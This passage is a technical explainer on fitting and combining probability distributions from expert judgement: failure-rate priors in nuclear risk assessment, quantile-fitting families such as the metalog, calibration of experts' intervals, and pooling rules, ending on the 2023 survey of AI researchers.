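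Another concern was that experts tend to give overly narrow ranges. Several plant studies in the early 1980s kept the 1975 ranges but treated their ends as the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. Martz (1984), in *On Broadening Failure Rate Distributions in PRA Uncertainty Analyses*, argued that this was generally excessive. In one case, the largest correction he could justify was to treat the ends as the 12th and 88th percentiles. Britton and colleagues suggest an even larger correction than the plant studies made, because they expect experts asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles to give values closer to the 25th and 75th.

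These reinterpretations have a large effect on a range of two orders of magnitude, even though its ends stay the same:

| Percentiles at the ends of the range | Error factor | Mean/median |
|---|---|---|
| 5th and 95th | 10 | 2.7 |
| 12th and 88th | 25 | 6.8 |
| 20th and 80th | 90 | 42 |
| 25th and 75th | 275 | 340 |

Most of the increase comes from values far above the top of the original range. For a diesel generator with a median failure rate of 0.003 per hour while running, treating the ends of the range as the 20th and 80th percentiles gives a mean of 0.13 per hour, or about one failure for every eight hours of running. Operators would quickly notice failures this frequent. An analyst who widens a range should therefore check whether the new mean is compatible with operating experience, or use a distribution with a thinner upper tail.

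### Updating with plant data

As plants accumulated operating records, analysts could use them to update their distributions. Bohn, Wheeler and Parry (1988), in *Approaches to Uncertainty Analysis in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, recommended three approaches for a study of the LaSalle nuclear plant in Illinois. If the plant has enough data on a component, the analyst can start from a noninformative prior and let the data determine the result. If the plant has only limited data, the analyst uses them to update an estimate based on data from elsewhere. The analyst uses expert opinion when data are limited or don't exist.

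Updating a lognormal prior usually requires numerical integration. Gamma and beta distributions are more convenient because the updated distribution belongs to the same family as the prior:

- For a failure rate λ, a gamma distribution has a density proportional to λ^(α−1)e^(−βλ) and a mean of α/β. After n failures in time t, the parameters become α + n and β + t.
- For a failure probability p, a beta distribution has a density proportional to p^(α−1)(1 − p)^(β−1) and a mean of α/(α + β). After f failures and s successes, the parameters become α + f and β + s.

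The lognormal distribution for a diesel generator's failure to start has a mean of 0.040 and a standard deviation of 0.032. A beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has α = 1.5 and β = 35, which carry about as much weight as earlier data showing 1.5 failures in 37 attempts. If a plant then records two failures in 100 attempts, the updated mean is (1.5 + 2)/(37 + 100), or about 0.025. The plant's records now influence the estimate more than the 1975 range does, so the original choice of error factor matters much less.

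### The constrained noninformative prior

An analyst may have a rough idea of the average failure rate but no good basis for choosing an error factor. The Jeffreys prior does not require one, but for a probability its mean is 0.5. Atwood (1994), in *Constrained Noninformative Priors*, called it ridiculous to assume that standby safety equipment is out of service half the time and fails to start half the time when it is available. With few data, that prior mean pulls the estimate strongly upwards.

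Atwood instead fixed the mean at a realistic value and used maximum entropy to make the distribution as close to the Jeffreys prior as possible. He later led the team that wrote the NRC's handbook on parameter estimation, NUREG/CR-6823 (2003), which includes the method.

For a rate with mean λ₀, the result is a gamma distribution with α = 1/2 and β = 1/(2λ₀), which has the same weight as half a failure in a period of 1/(2λ₀). For a probability, the exact formula is inconvenient, so Atwood tabulated beta distributions with the same mean and variance. For a mean of 0.1, the beta approximation has α = 0.342 and β = 3.08. The exact distribution has 95.7% of its probability below the approximation's 95th percentile, so the two are close.

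Atwood tested the method on a system that injects cooling water into boiling water reactors in an emergency. The data covered seven years and six types of failure, including operators' failed attempts to recover the system. Combining all seven years gave a mean failure probability of 0.058, with a 90% interval from 0.024 to 0.103. When he analysed each year separately with the Jeffreys prior, every year appeared worse than the combined result, because each year had so few demands that the prior pulled all the estimates towards 0.5.

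The data on whether the system was out of service for testing or maintenance show how this happened. Over the seven years, it was out of service on one of 63 demands. Updating the Jeffreys prior with these totals gives a mean of 1.5/64, or 0.023. Atwood's table then gives a constrained prior with α of about 0.46 and β of about 19.3. In 1993, there were two demands and the system was in service both times:

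| Prior for 1993 | Prior mean | Mean after two demands without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0.5/3 = 0.17 |
| Constrained noninformative | 0.023 | 0.46/21.8 = 0.021 |

With constrained priors for all six types of failure, the yearly results were comparable to the combined result, with wider intervals. But the prior means came from totals that included the year under study, so the analysis used each year's data twice. Atwood acknowledged that when the mean is estimated from data, the prior should also reflect the uncertainty in that estimate, which the prior in his example did not.

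The constrained prior has a thinner upper tail than a lognormal with the same mean and an error factor of 10, as the previous section showed for a mean of 0.01, so surprising data shift its mean more slowly. Suppose the prior mean is one failure in 1,000 years and a plant then has three failures in ten years. With the constrained prior, the updated mean is 3.5/510, or about 0.007 per year. With the lognormal, it is about 0.06 per year, nine times higher but still well below the observed rate of 0.3. An analyst who considers the prior mean a rough guess may therefore prefer the lognormal.

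Idaho National Laboratory, which maintains failure data for the NRC, advises checking whether a prior and a plant's data are consistent before combining them. Three failures in ten years would be inconsistent with a prior mean of one failure in 1,000 years. In that case, the analyst should find out whether the plant is unusual or the prior is wrong, instead of accepting the updated estimate.

*Zero failure data* (Atwood and Vaurio, 2014) compares several estimation approaches for equipment that has never failed. Upper confidence limits and ordinary noninformative priors give pessimistic estimates, while pooling data from similar equipment is often more accurate. The paper discusses the constrained noninformative prior for cases where only generic data or summary figures are available.

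### Current practice

The NRC's standard plant models now use beta distributions for failure probabilities per demand and gamma distributions for rates. The inputs come from *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021), which mostly uses data from 2006 to 2020. It covers equipment failures, time out of service for testing or maintenance, special operational problems such as pump restarts, and the events that can start an accident.

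Earlier versions of Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* typically used data from 1998 onwards. The report explains that performance had continued to improve, and that the analysts switched to the most recent 15 years after comments from the industry. Many events that start accidents are so rare that the analysts needed longer periods for them. Choosing a period requires judgement even when data are plentiful, because a longer record reduces random error but may describe equipment and practices that have since changed.

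For very rare events, the result can still depend mostly on the prior. Idaho National Laboratory (2007) gave the frequency of a large loss-of-coolant accident in a boiling water reactor as a gamma distribution with α = 0.47 and a mean of 6.8 per million years of reactor operation. In the same units, the median was 2.9 and the 5th and 95th percentiles were 0.019 and 27. The 95th percentile is nine times the median, but the median is about 150 times the 5th percentile. The formulas for the error factor agree for a lognormal but give very different values here, so an analyst who converts this distribution to a lognormal has to decide which percentiles to preserve.

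For use in the NRC's plant models, the laboratory rounded α to 0.5 and the mean to 7 in a million. The result is the constrained noninformative prior with that mean, and it counts as much as observing half an accident in about 71,000 reactor-years. Another 1,000 reactor-years without an accident would lower the mean by only 1.4%. One accident in that time would roughly triple the mean, compared with multiplying it by nearly six under a lognormal prior with the same mean and an error factor of 10.

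## Fitting a distribution to an expert's quantiles

The Reactor Safety Study always fitted a lognormal distribution to two percentiles. An analyst who interviews an expert can ask for more percentiles and consider other families of distributions (sets of curves that share a formula and differ only in the values of a few parameters). Distributions from different families can match the same percentiles exactly and still give extreme values very different probabilities.

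### Which quantiles to ask for

Interviewers usually ask for the median and one percentile on each side of it, such as the 25th and 75th or the 5th and 95th. *Hybrid elicitation and quantile-parametrized likelihood* (Perepolkin, Goodrich and Sahlin, 2023) repeats earlier advice not to ask experts for standard deviations or other summary statistics, except possibly the mean.

The 25th and 75th percentiles, or quartiles, are relatively easy to judge. After giving a median, the expert splits the values above it into two equally likely parts, then does the same for the values below it. But half the probability lies outside the quartiles, where the expert has given no values. The 5th and 95th percentiles leave only 10% outside, but they are harder to judge because the expert has to think about one-in-twenty events.

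When eliciting a median, it's safer to ask for the value that the quantity is equally likely to be above or below. Murray and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts asked for a central estimate tend to report the most likely value instead. For a lognormal with a median of 10 and an error factor of 10, the most likely value is only 1.4.

Experts may also give a symmetric range out of habit. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*, a 2025 mapping study of clinical trials, reports that some experts think the distribution must be symmetric because their statistical training relied so heavily on the normal curve.

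### How many quantiles a family can match

A family with two adjustable parameters can usually match two quantiles exactly. For a lognormal, the calculation takes a few lines. Suppose an expert puts the 10th percentile at 2 and the 75th at 30:

1. The logarithms of these values are 0.693 and 3.401.
2. In a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is 1.282 standard deviations below the mean and the 75th is 0.674 above it. Therefore μ − 1.282σ = 0.693 and μ + 0.674σ = 3.401.
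3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 1.956σ = 2.708, so σ = 1.384.
4. Substituting σ into the first equation gives μ = 2.467.

The median is e^2.467, or 11.8. The mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 31, slightly above the expert's 75th percentile. The error-factor formula in the previous section is the special case in which the two percentiles are equally far from the median.

A third quantile from the expert may not lie on the lognormal curve fitted to the first two. If it doesn't, the analyst can accept an approximate fit or use a distribution family with more parameters.

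### Least squares and the SHELF software

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, is a set of methods for interviewing experts, with software that fits distributions to their answers. For each distribution family, the software finds the parameters that minimise the sum of squared differences between the cumulative probabilities the expert stated and those of the fitted distribution. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes this approach as standard, but proposes asking experts to give example values and say how plausible each is.

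The families available depend on the limits the analyst supplies:

| Limits supplied | Families fitted |
|---|---|
| None | Normal, Student-t, skew-normal |
| Lower | The above, plus gamma, lognormal and log-t |
| Upper | The first three, plus mirror images of the gamma, lognormal and log-t |
| Both | All of the above, plus beta |

A Student-t distribution looks like a normal curve with heavier tails, which get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom falls. In a log-t distribution, the logarithm of the quantity's distance above its lower limit follows a Student-t. According to SHELF's manual page *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities*, the software uses three degrees of freedom unless the analyst changes the setting, rather than estimating the number from the expert's answers.

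Even when an analyst supplies a limit, the software still fits some distributions that extend beyond it, such as the normal, which has no limits. To make the limit affect that fit, the analyst has to enter it as a judgement, such as a zero probability of a value below 0.

The software's tutorial uses an election in which two experts agree that a candidate's share of the vote has quartiles of 25% and 40% and a median of 30%. With limits of 0 and 100%, the fitted curves include:

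| Family | Fitted chance of 30% or less (stated: 50%) | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 45% | 12.5% | 50.4% |
| Student-t | 45% | 7.5% | 55.1% |
| Gamma | 46% | 16.2% | 53.2% |
| Lognormal | 47% | 17.3% | 55.3% |
| Log-t | 47% | 14.8% | 64.1% |
| Beta | 46% | 15.2% | 51.2% |
| Flat between stated values | 50% | 5.0% | 88.0% |

The experts never stated the 5th and 95th percentiles, so it is important to show them the fitted values. They may find a 5% chance of more than 64% of the vote absurd, even though the log-t fits their three answers well. The tutorial calls the log-t the best fit but suggests that the beta, which has the right limits, would probably be adequate.

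A distribution can fit best for reasons unrelated to the expert's beliefs. In the same tutorial, an expert working alone gives a median of 30% and quartiles of 25% and 35%. A normal and a Student-t distribution both pass through all three points, with squared errors of about 10⁻³¹ and 10⁻¹¹, and the difference between those errors comes from numerical rounding. However, the 99.9th percentile is 53% of the vote under the normal and 97% under the Student-t. The manual also warns that with only three judgements, the skew-normal is likely to fit best because it has three parameters.

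Least squares on cumulative probabilities can also hide large errors in the tails. If an expert gives 1, 20 and 100 as the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and the analyst fits a lognormal, the fitted median is 19.9 and the 95th percentile is 104, but the 5th percentile is 3.8. The fitted curve gives only a 0.14% chance of a value below 1, where the expert said 5%, but the method counts this as an error of less than five percentage points. The total squared error is 0.0024. In another of the tutorial's examples, every fit has a larger total squared error, and SHELF describes them all as probably adequate.

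An analyst who instead minimises squared errors in the logarithms of the quantiles gets percentiles of 1.3, 12.6 and 126. This fit matches the tails better, but its median is far below 20. The 99.9th percentile is about 440 with the first method and 950 with the second, so the analyst should record the fitting rule as well as the distribution family.

### Three families through the same three points

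Consider again the expert who puts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles at 1, 10 and 100. On a logarithmic scale, the median is exactly halfway between the other two answers, so any family that is symmetric on that scale can match all three. Three such families are:

- **Log-uniform.** With 1 and 100 as percentiles instead of absolute limits, the full range runs from 0.77 to 129.
- **Lognormal.** The median and the error factor are both 10.
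- **Log-t with three degrees of freedom.** The 95th percentile of a standard Student-t is 2.353, so the logarithm is ln 10 plus a Student-t value multiplied by ln 10/2.353, or 0.978.

| | Log-uniform | Lognormal | Log-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 1, 10, 100 | 1, 10, 100 | 1, 10, 100 |
| 75th percentile | 36 | 26 | 21 |
| 99th percentile | 123 | 260 | 850 |
| 99.9th percentile | 128 | 756 | 219,000 |
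| Mean | 25 | 27 | infinite |
| Chance above 1,000 | 0 | 0.05% | 0.9% |

The expert's answers determine the middle of the distribution fairly well. At the 75th percentile, the highest of the three values is only 1.7 times the lowest. Beyond the 95th percentile, the answers fix only the total probability, 5%, and the choice of family determines how far it extends. At the 99.9th percentile, the highest value is about 1,700 times the lowest.

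The log-uniform and lognormal have similar means partly by coincidence. The log-uniform has more probability between 36 and 100, but the lognormal has a longer tail, and these differences nearly cancel out. An analyst who compared only those two means might wrongly conclude that the choice of distribution family doesn't matter.

The log-t has an infinite mean for any finite number of degrees of freedom because its tail shrinks too slowly. With three degrees of freedom, for example, the chance that a Student-t value exceeds t falls roughly in proportion to 1/t³, but the quantity being modeled grows exponentially with t.

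A Monte Carlo simulation always produces a finite average, so it can hide the fact that the log-t distribution has an infinite mean. The 99.99th percentile of the log-t is about 27 billion. A run of 10,000 draws has a 63% chance of including at least one value above that, which would by itself raise the average above 2.7 million. Another run might give an average in the hundreds. Truncating the distribution makes the mean finite, but its value then depends on the cut-off: about 25 for a cut-off of 1,000, 43 for 10,000 and 300 for a million. SHELF has an option to exclude log-t distributions from its best-fit selection, and an analyst who needs a mean should normally use it.

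### The metalog distribution

Some newer families, called quantile-parameterised distributions, can match three or more quantiles exactly. The expert's quantiles determine the curve directly or through a simple calculation. The best known of these families is the metalog, which the decision analyst Thomas Keelin published in 2016.

Most distributions have a formula for the density or cumulative probability. The metalog has one for the quantile function Q(p), which gives the p quantile. Khokhlov (2021), in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*, sets out the terms. The first four are:

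Q(p) = a₁ + a₂ logit(p) + a₃(p − ½) logit(p) + a₄(p − ½) + …

Here logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds of p. With two terms, Q(p) gives the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal. According to Analytica's software manual, *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution*, the third term adjusts skewness and the fourth adjusts the weight of the tails. To simulate a value, a computer only has to draw p uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculate Q(p).

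Each quantile gives one linear equation in the coefficients, so three quantiles determine three terms. At p = 0.95, the log-odds are 2.944. For the answers 1, 10 and 100, the equations are:

- At the median, both other terms are zero, so a₁ = 10.
- At the 95th percentile, 10 + 2.944a₂ + 1.325a₃ = 100.
- At the 5th percentile, 10 − 2.944a₂ + 1.325a₃ = 1.

Adding the last two equations gives a₃ = 30.6, and subtracting one from the other gives a₂ = 16.8. The formula passes through all three points, but it isn't a valid distribution because its 10th percentile, −0.07, is below its 5th percentile, 1. A quantile function must never fall as p rises. With three terms, this requires |a₃| to be at most about 1.67 times a₂, and here it is 1.82 times.

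If there are more quantiles than terms, the analyst fits the coefficients by least squares, and the curve may not pass through every point. SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) recommends checking every fit for validity and reducing the number of terms if the fit is invalid. By default, Analytica's software gives a warning and returns no result for an invalid fit, but users can override this. It also adds constraints that make the tails point in the right directions, which produces valid fits in some cases where Keelin's original method could not.

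### What bounds do to a metalog

For the answers 1, 10 and 100, a better solution is to use the fact that the quantity can't be negative. The analyst fits the metalog to ln(x − L), where L is the lower bound, and then converts the result back. If there is also an upper bound U, the analyst fits the metalog to ln((x − L)/(U − x)) instead.

With a lower bound of 0, the logarithms of the answers are evenly spaced, so a₃ is zero and the result is a log-logistic distribution. It has a 99.9th percentile of about 2,200 and a mean of 39. Adding an upper bound changes the tail without changing the three percentiles:

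| Upper bound | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| 200 | 197 |
| 1,000 | 739 |
| 10,000 | 1,850 |
| None | 2,220 |

A log-logistic distribution also has an infinite mean if its 95th percentile is at least 19 times its median, as it would be for an expert who answered 0.5, 10 and 200. An analyst who uses a metalog with a lower bound and no upper bound should therefore check that the mean is finite.

Bounds don't make up for missing quantiles. Analytica's manual gives an example in which the median yearly rainfall level is 5 and the levels exceeded once every 10, 100 and 500 years are 12, 25 and 60. A four-term metalog with a lower bound of 0 passes through all four points and is valid, but it puts the 5th percentile at about 0.001 because none of the points covers unusually dry years. This would be a serious error in a drought model, though harmless in a flood model.

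Adding terms to a metalog can produce unexpected fits. In a SAS example, the fit gains a second peak at six terms and becomes invalid at nine. Results can also depend on the software version. Analytica changed the order of the terms in version 6.5, so some metalogs with seven or more terms now give different results.

### Comparison with familiar families

Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, compare the metalog with other quantile-parameterised distributions and with conventional ones. The Myerson distribution takes a median and two percentiles equally far from it in probability, such as the 5th and 95th. If these are q₁, q₂ and q₃, its quantile function is

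Q(p) = q₂ + (q₃ − q₂)(β^κ − 1)/(β − 1)

where β = (q₃ − q₂)/(q₂ − q₁) measures the skew, and κ is the standard normal quantile for p divided by the one for the upper percentile. For 1, 10 and 100, β is 10 and the formula simplifies to 10 × 10^κ, which is the lognormal distribution from the earlier table. The Johnson quantile-parameterised distribution, which lets the expert set the bounds, gives the same lognormal if the lower bound is 0.

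Even a distribution that matches the expert's quantiles exactly therefore depends on an assumption about the tail. Replacing the normal quantiles in the Myerson formula with logistic ones gives the log-logistic distribution above. Replacing them with quantiles of the hyperbolic secant distribution, another bell curve, raises the 99.9th percentile to about 3,500 and the mean to 68. Perepolkin and colleagues acknowledge that the expert's quantiles do not control the tail of an unbounded distribution, but they expect only slight variations in shape. For a range of two orders of magnitude, the variations are slight only in the middle of the distribution.

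The main advantage of Johnson and metalog distributions over familiar families is that they more closely fit answers that are skewed in unusual ways. In one of the review's examples, experts gave five percentiles for the share of imported citrus fruit infested by a moth. A Johnson distribution passed through three of them exactly, while a beta distribution only approximated them. No lognormal can match the answers 1, 20 and 100, but a three-term metalog with a lower bound of 0 passes through all three and has a 99.9th percentile of about 730.

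The families also differ in how they handle bounds and extra quantiles. When fitted to quantiles of 1, 20 and 100, the Myerson distribution has an implied lower bound of −4.9, which the analyst would need to notice. The metalog is the only family in the review that can fit more than three quantiles, or quantiles that aren't evenly placed around the median, but it is also one of the families that can produce an invalid curve.

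Analysts sometimes try several of these families in turn. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, first fitted a metalog to each respondent's forecasts. If the metalog failed its checks, the survey tried a Johnson distribution for some question formats, and then a shifted lognormal. This lets analysts use more of the responses, but two people's fitted tails may differ partly because they come from different families.

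### Justified and convenient families

A mechanism such as the multiplication of many factors can justify a lognormal, but the argument is strongest for the middle of the distribution. For example, a product of three log-uniform factors is roughly lognormal near its median, but unlike a lognormal, it has a maximum value.

The log-t with three degrees of freedom is also the standard Bayesian prediction for the next observation from a lognormal distribution when someone has four observations and knows nothing else about its median or spread. An expert whose knowledge resembles four data points might therefore have a reason to use three degrees of freedom, but otherwise the number is just a software default.

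The metalog has no such mechanism. In *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form*, Keelin, Chrisman and Savage (2019) present it as able to represent virtually any continuous shape. This flexibility makes it useful for drawing a smooth curve through many reliable quantiles, but it also means that a good fit is no evidence that the curve is right beyond them. According to Perepolkin and colleagues, analysts often choose conventional families for convenience too, because those families simplify later calculations or are available in the software.

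### Asking about the tail

When no mechanism favours one family, the analyst can ask the expert another question. "What is the chance that the value exceeds 200?" would not help much with 1, 10 and 100, because the lognormal implies 1.6% and the log-t 2.7%, and few experts can tell these apart. It's easier to ask the expert to suppose that the value has turned out to be above 100:

| Family | Median, if above 100 | Chance above 1,000, if above 100 |
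|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 114 | 0 |
| Lognormal | 155 | 1% |
| Log-logistic | 175 | 6% |
| Log-t, three degrees of freedom | 225 | 18% |

If an expert can describe a realistic way for the value to exceed 1,000, that is a reason to reject the log-uniform distribution. If they also think that a value above 100 has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 1,000, their judgment is close to the log-t distribution.

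Perepolkin and colleagues suggest a similar check. If the expert's extra percentile is further out than the fitted curve implies, the analyst switches to a family with heavier tails. Their ranking of the families is based on the eighths of the distribution, so it uses no information beyond the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles. The analyst should therefore compare the new curve with the expert's tail answer instead of relying on the ranking.

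One answer about the tail may still not determine the mean. Suppose the expert says there is a 5% chance of exceeding 1,000 if the value is above 100. The log-logistic distribution and a log-t with nine degrees of freedom are both close to this. Both have a 99.9th percentile of about 2,200, but the log-logistic has a mean of 39, while the log-t's mean is infinite. If the model's output depends on the mean, the analyst also needs to ask what would stop the quantity from reaching a million or a billion, and use the answer to set an upper bound.

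## Correcting overconfident intervals and combining experts

Fitting a curve to an expert's percentiles assumes that those percentiles are accurate. If the 5th and 95th percentiles are accurate, the true value should fall between them about 90% of the time. Researchers test this with calibration questions, whose answers the expert doesn't know but the researchers know or will soon learn.

### How often 90% intervals contain the truth

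People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008, *Overconfidence in interval estimates*). Earlier studies had mixed results on whether expertise reduces overconfidence, and McKenzie et al. found experts about as overconfident as novices.

The largest collections of expert answers come from studies that used a method developed by Roger Cooke. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) analysed about 5,000 of these 90% intervals and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examined 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts in 49 more recent studies. Each expert gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 7 to 21 questions from their own field. The true values were concentrated in the very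 low and very high percentiles of the experts' distributions, as expected if the intervals were too narrow.

Nane and Cooke give full results for a 2018 study of ice sheets, in which 20 experts gave 90% intervals for 16 calibration questions. Of the 320 intervals, 173 contained the true value, 128 missed it and 19 had it at an endpoint, so 54 to 60% were right, depending on how endpoints are counted. One expert's intervals contained at least 14 of the 16 true values, while another's contained at most four. The experts also shared errors. On one question, 15 of the 20 gave a 95th percentile that was below the true value.

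Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, reports that only 140 of 530 experts (26%) in 49 studies passed a statistical test of accuracy that a perfectly calibrated expert would pass 95% of the time.

### Rescaling an interval

One remedy is to let experts choose their own confidence level. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) describes a four-step procedure in which the expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, then states how likely the interval is to contain the truth. In that study, experts were less overconfident with this procedure than when they were assigned a confidence level in advance.

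The analyst then has to convert the answers to a common confidence level, which requires an assumption about the distribution's shape. Suppose an expert's best guess is 10, and they are 60% confident that the value is between 5 and 20. A simple linear rule multiplies each distance from the best guess by 90/60, which gives a 90% interval of 2.5 to 25. A lognormal distribution with a median of 10 gives 2.6 to 39. If the expert were only 30% confident, the linear rule would give a lower limit of −5.

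Some versions of the procedure ask for the interval before the best guess, hoping that considering extremes first will improve the answers. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* compared the two orders and found no significant overall effect in eight of nine tests, and no effect on the calibration of the intervals. Both groups stated their own confidence, so the comparison does not test the effect of the confidence step.

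Another remedy is to widen every interval by the same factor. If 90% intervals contain the truth half the time, the analyst can treat their ends as the 25th and 75th percentiles, as some aerospace analysts suggest for failure rates. For a normal distribution, this makes the 90% interval 2.44 times as wide (1.645/0.674). For a lognormal distribution, the interval widens by that factor on a log scale. If it originally spanned two orders of magnitude, the mean rises more than a hundredfold (discussed in the section on nuclear risk assessment).

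A fixed factor also treats all experts alike, so in the ice sheet study it would have worsened the intervals of the expert who was already well calibrated. It can't correct a misplaced median either. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), thinks the research shows that no mathematical correction works consistently, but that changing how people are asked might help a lot. He recalls one method that asks for something like a histogram of possible values instead of an interval.

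### Weighting experts by performance

Cooke's method, also called the Classical Model, uses calibration questions to decide how much weight each expert gets. It works in four steps:

1. Count how many true values fall below the expert's 5th percentile, between the 5th and 50th, between the 50th and 95th, and above the 95th. Dividing by the number of questions n gives four shares, s₁ to s₄. The expected shares, p₁ to p₄, are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
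2. Calculate 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), which is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.
3. Measure how informative the expert is, meaning how concentrated their distributions are compared with a uniform distribution over a range slightly wider than all the experts' answers and the true value.
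4. Multiply the two scores, give zero weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off, and scale the remaining weights to add up to 1.

Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. For the first expert, five true values fall in each of the two middle groups and none fall outside the interval, which gives an accuracy of 0.55. For the second, the four groups contain three, two, three and two true values, in order, so half fall outside the interval and the accuracy is 0.014. Even if the second expert's answers are twice as informative, the first expert gets about 20 times the weight. With an accuracy cut-off of 0.05, the second expert gets no weight.

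Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested performance weighting in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* by calculating weights from about 80% of each study's calibration questions and applying them to the rest. For a study with ten questions, they repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the two test questions. Performance weights had a higher combined score (accuracy times informativeness) than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies.

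Performance weighting improved on equal weighting by producing narrower distributions. On the test questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weighting therefore mainly gives a more informative answer without losing much calibration. An analyst who only wants to correct overconfidence gets most of the benefit from equal weights.

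*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises earlier tests of performance weights for setting and judging the weights on the same questions, and for using Cooke's own scoring formula to judge them. Testing on separate questions answers only the first criticism. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) tried five measures of accuracy, and performance weights scored better than equal weights on four of them.

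The evidence is mixed on whether differences between experts persist. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts varied less than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with calibration questions may have limited value. In the ice sheet study, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true value fell in an expert's distribution, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. But Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that whether the 90% interval contained the true value depended more on the expert than on the question. Cooke and colleagues also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels could not reproduce the differences in performance seen in the real ones, so those differences were not just luck.

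The scores are still rough. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that the chi-square approximation is not very good when there are few questions. It also assumes that the questions are independent, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for when they aren't. For a new type of risk, the harder problem is finding calibration questions similar enough to the quantity of interest.

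### Four ways to pool distributions

Pooling means combining several experts' distributions into one. An analyst can average the probabilities the experts give to each value, average the values they give for each percentile, take a median, or take the geometric mean of their odds.

Suppose one expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 1, 10 and 100, and another's are 100, 1,000 and 10,000. If both distributions are lognormal, the pooled percentiles are:

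| Pooling rule | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 1.7 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Average the quantiles | 50.5 | 505 | 5,050 |
| Average the logarithms of the quantiles | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 16 | 100 | 620 |

Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution that covers most of both experts' ranges. This makes sense if one of them is probably right and the analyst doesn't know which. The first expert thought a value below 50 was very likely. Averaging the probabilities gives such a value a 45% chance, but averaging the quantiles gives it only 5%, even though both methods produce the same mean, about 1,345.

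Cooke and colleagues give a starker example. If two experts' 90% intervals are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, averaging the quantiles gives 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider very unlikely. The width of the result is the average of the two widths, however far apart the experts are. When the analyst averages probabilities, disagreement adds to the spread. For two experts with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the pooled variance is

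(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/4

If the two distributions in this example are normal, averaging probabilities gives a standard deviation of 5.0, compared with 0.3 for averaging quantiles.

Across the 49 studies, Cooke's accuracy test rejected the averaged quantiles in 28 and the averaged probabilities in two. Chance alone would produce about two rejections even if the pooled distributions were perfectly calibrated. Averaging probabilities therefore corrects much of the experts' overconfidence without explicitly widening their intervals, because those intervals are centred in different places.

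Pooling the experts' distributions also improves central estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the median of the pooled distribution was close to 200. Cooke and colleagues found that, over all the questions, averaging the medians typically gave errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted pool.

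The geometric mean of odds reacts most strongly to a probability near 0 or 1. The analyst converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of the n experts, takes the nth root and converts the result back to a probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares the first two pairs of forecasts below:

| Two experts' forecasts | Average probability | Geometric mean of odds |
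|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0% and 10% | 5% | 0% |

The arithmetic mean of the experts' forecasts barely changes if one expert gives 0.1% instead of 1%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to the difference, which helps if the extreme forecast reflects real knowledge and hurts if it reflects overconfidence. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, regardless of the other forecasts.

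The median of two forecasts is their average, so the two can differ only with at least three experts. If the middle of three forecasts is 5%, the median is 5% whether the lowest is 1%, 0.1% or 0%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme a minority's forecasts are, which protects against careless answers but also discards a well-founded warning.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI shows how much these choices can matter. It asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated this for every *occupation*. Half of each group gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the rest gave probabilities for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years away.

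Each respondent supplied three points on a cumulative curve. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, fitted a gamma distribution to each of 1,714 responses to the question about tasks and averaged the resulting probabilities.

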